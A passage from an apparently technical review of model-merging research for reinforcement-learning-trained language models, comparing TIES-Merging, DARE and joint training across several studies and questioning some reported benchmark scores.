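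Measurement problems may explain more. In *Sparsity Curse*, the 1.5B base model solved only 33.9 percent of MATH. Zhang and colleagues found that the same model solved 31.7 percent of AIME 2024, which is far harder. DeepScaleR scored 52.8 percent on MATH in *Sparsity Curse* and 40.3 percent on AIME in Zhang and colleagues' paper. The scoring in *Sparsity Curse* probably missed many correct answers, perhaps because the responses were cut off or had an unexpected format. A coding model in the same paper scored 57.3 percent on MATH but 4.8 percent on the much easier GSM8K. If merging changes how a model formats or finishes its answers, the scoring could show a large loss of ability where there was none.

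The paper also reports the same plain-averaging scores, 55.64 on GSM8K and 47.34 on MATH, for two different pairs of models. This is more likely a copying mistake, or one merged model tested twice, than a coincidence.

Zhang and colleagues also merged DeepScaleR with Archer-Code, a coding model from the same base. With TIES-Merging, the merged model scored 42.1 on AIME 2024, above DeepScaleR's 40.3, and 31.4 on LiveCodeBench, just below Archer-Code's 31.8. *Sparsity Curse* used TIES-Merging to combine DeepScaleR with DeepCoder, and the HumanEval score fell to 16.5 percent from the parents' 32.9 and 36.6. The coding models differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but sparse reinforcement-learning updates evidently don't always make merging fail.

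In Zhang and colleagues' merging results, the merge by task arithmetic and the control without step 4 have identical AIME scores, which is odd because they add different weight differences. Both average 36.25 percent and solve 63.33 percent of problems within 32 attempts.

On balance, the evidence favors Ren and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' five specialists merged well, and so did most combinations of public agents in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*. However, neither side reports the decisive experiment for merging one model back, which is to scale that model's weight difference and add it to the base without a second model.

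### What DARE changed in these merges

Comparisons of merging with and without DARE are somewhat more relevant because they show whether performance holds up when some of the weight differences from reinforcement learning are randomly dropped, although they all merge several models. The scores are averages over each study's tests.

| Merge | Drop rate | Without DARE | With DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
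| Wang and colleagues, task arithmetic | 0.8 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, TIES-Merging | 0.8 | 61.0 | 60.8 |
| Ren and colleagues, TIES-Merging | Apparently 0.2 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| *Sparsity Curse*, 7B, averaging | 0.9 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| *Behavior Knowledge Merge*, coding + tool use | Best of 0.1 to 0.9 | 49.3 | 55.9 |
| *Behavior Knowledge Merge*, coding + memory | Best of 0.1 to 0.9 | 58.0 | 59.6 |
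| *Behavior Knowledge Merge*, tool use + memory | Best of 0.1 to 0.9 | 74.2 | 66.9 |

DARE made almost no difference in the first four comparisons, even at drop rates of 0.8 and 0.9. This is mildly reassuring, because the calculations for sparse differences suggested that such rates might be risky. However, the 7B merges in *Sparsity Curse* had already lost much of their ability, so there might have been less left for DARE to damage.

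The last three results vary too much to support a general claim. When the researchers merged the tool-use and memory agents, DARE removed almost all of the memory agent's improvement over the base model. The four memory tests averaged 58.8 with DARE, 73.4 without it and 58.6 for the base model. The same memory agent kept its skill when the researchers used DARE to merge it with the coding agent. They chose settings separately for each merge, which could explain the difference.

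Ren and colleagues ran another test on single models that bears on DARE. They added random noise to a specialist's weights, equal in length to the shift that merging it with another model would cause. The noise hardly affected the specialist's performance on its own task, whether the specialist was trained by SFT or reinforcement learning. If the shift came from averaging two perpendicular weight differences of equal length, the noise would be about 0.71 times as long as each difference, the same as DARE's noise at a drop rate of one third. But DARE adds noise only to the changed weights, and the test did not cover general abilities.

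### Merging compared with joint training

Training one model on all the tasks together is an alternative to merging specialists. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks in simulated apps. McClendon trained one Qwen3-8B specialist on the easiest tasks, another on medium-difficulty tasks, and a joint model on both sets. The final test had 168 tasks. The last column gives partial credit, the average share of a task's automatic checks that the model passed.

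| Model | Tasks completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.6% | not reported |
| Easy-task specialist | 12.5% | 0.379 |
| Medium-task specialist | 13.7% | 0.523 |
| TIES-Merging | 14.3% | 0.446 |
| RAM+ | 15.5% | 0.459 |
| Joint training | 16.1% | 0.539 |

The differences in completed tasks among the trained models are too small to distinguish from chance. The joint model and RAM+ were one task apart. Partial credit separates the models more clearly, and by that measure both the joint model and the medium-task specialist beat the merges. McClendon warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because he trained each model only once and the merges completed slightly more tasks than the medium-task specialist.

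The specialists were LoRA adapters, which usually change nearly every weight in the matrices they modify. Their updates overlapped on about 65 percent of the weights but were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10. RAM+ therefore had few unique changes to protect, which may be why it performed about as well as TIES-Merging. These results help in choosing between merging specialists and training jointly, but they don't show whether merging one specialist back into its base would restore anything.

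Wang and colleagues also found that merging and joint training performed about equally well. Their best merged model averaged 61.0 and a jointly trained model averaged 61.2. Joint training took 64 percent as much computing time as training the five specialist models.

Their specialists' scores before merging are more informative about merging back than the scores after merging. Wang and colleagues compared each of the five specialists with the supervised model it started from on all nine benchmarks. Scores rose in 42 of the 45 comparisons and fell by less than one point in the other three. On these benchmarks, the specialists had lost almost no ability that merging back could recover, and merging would have risked their gains in both the target domain and other domains.
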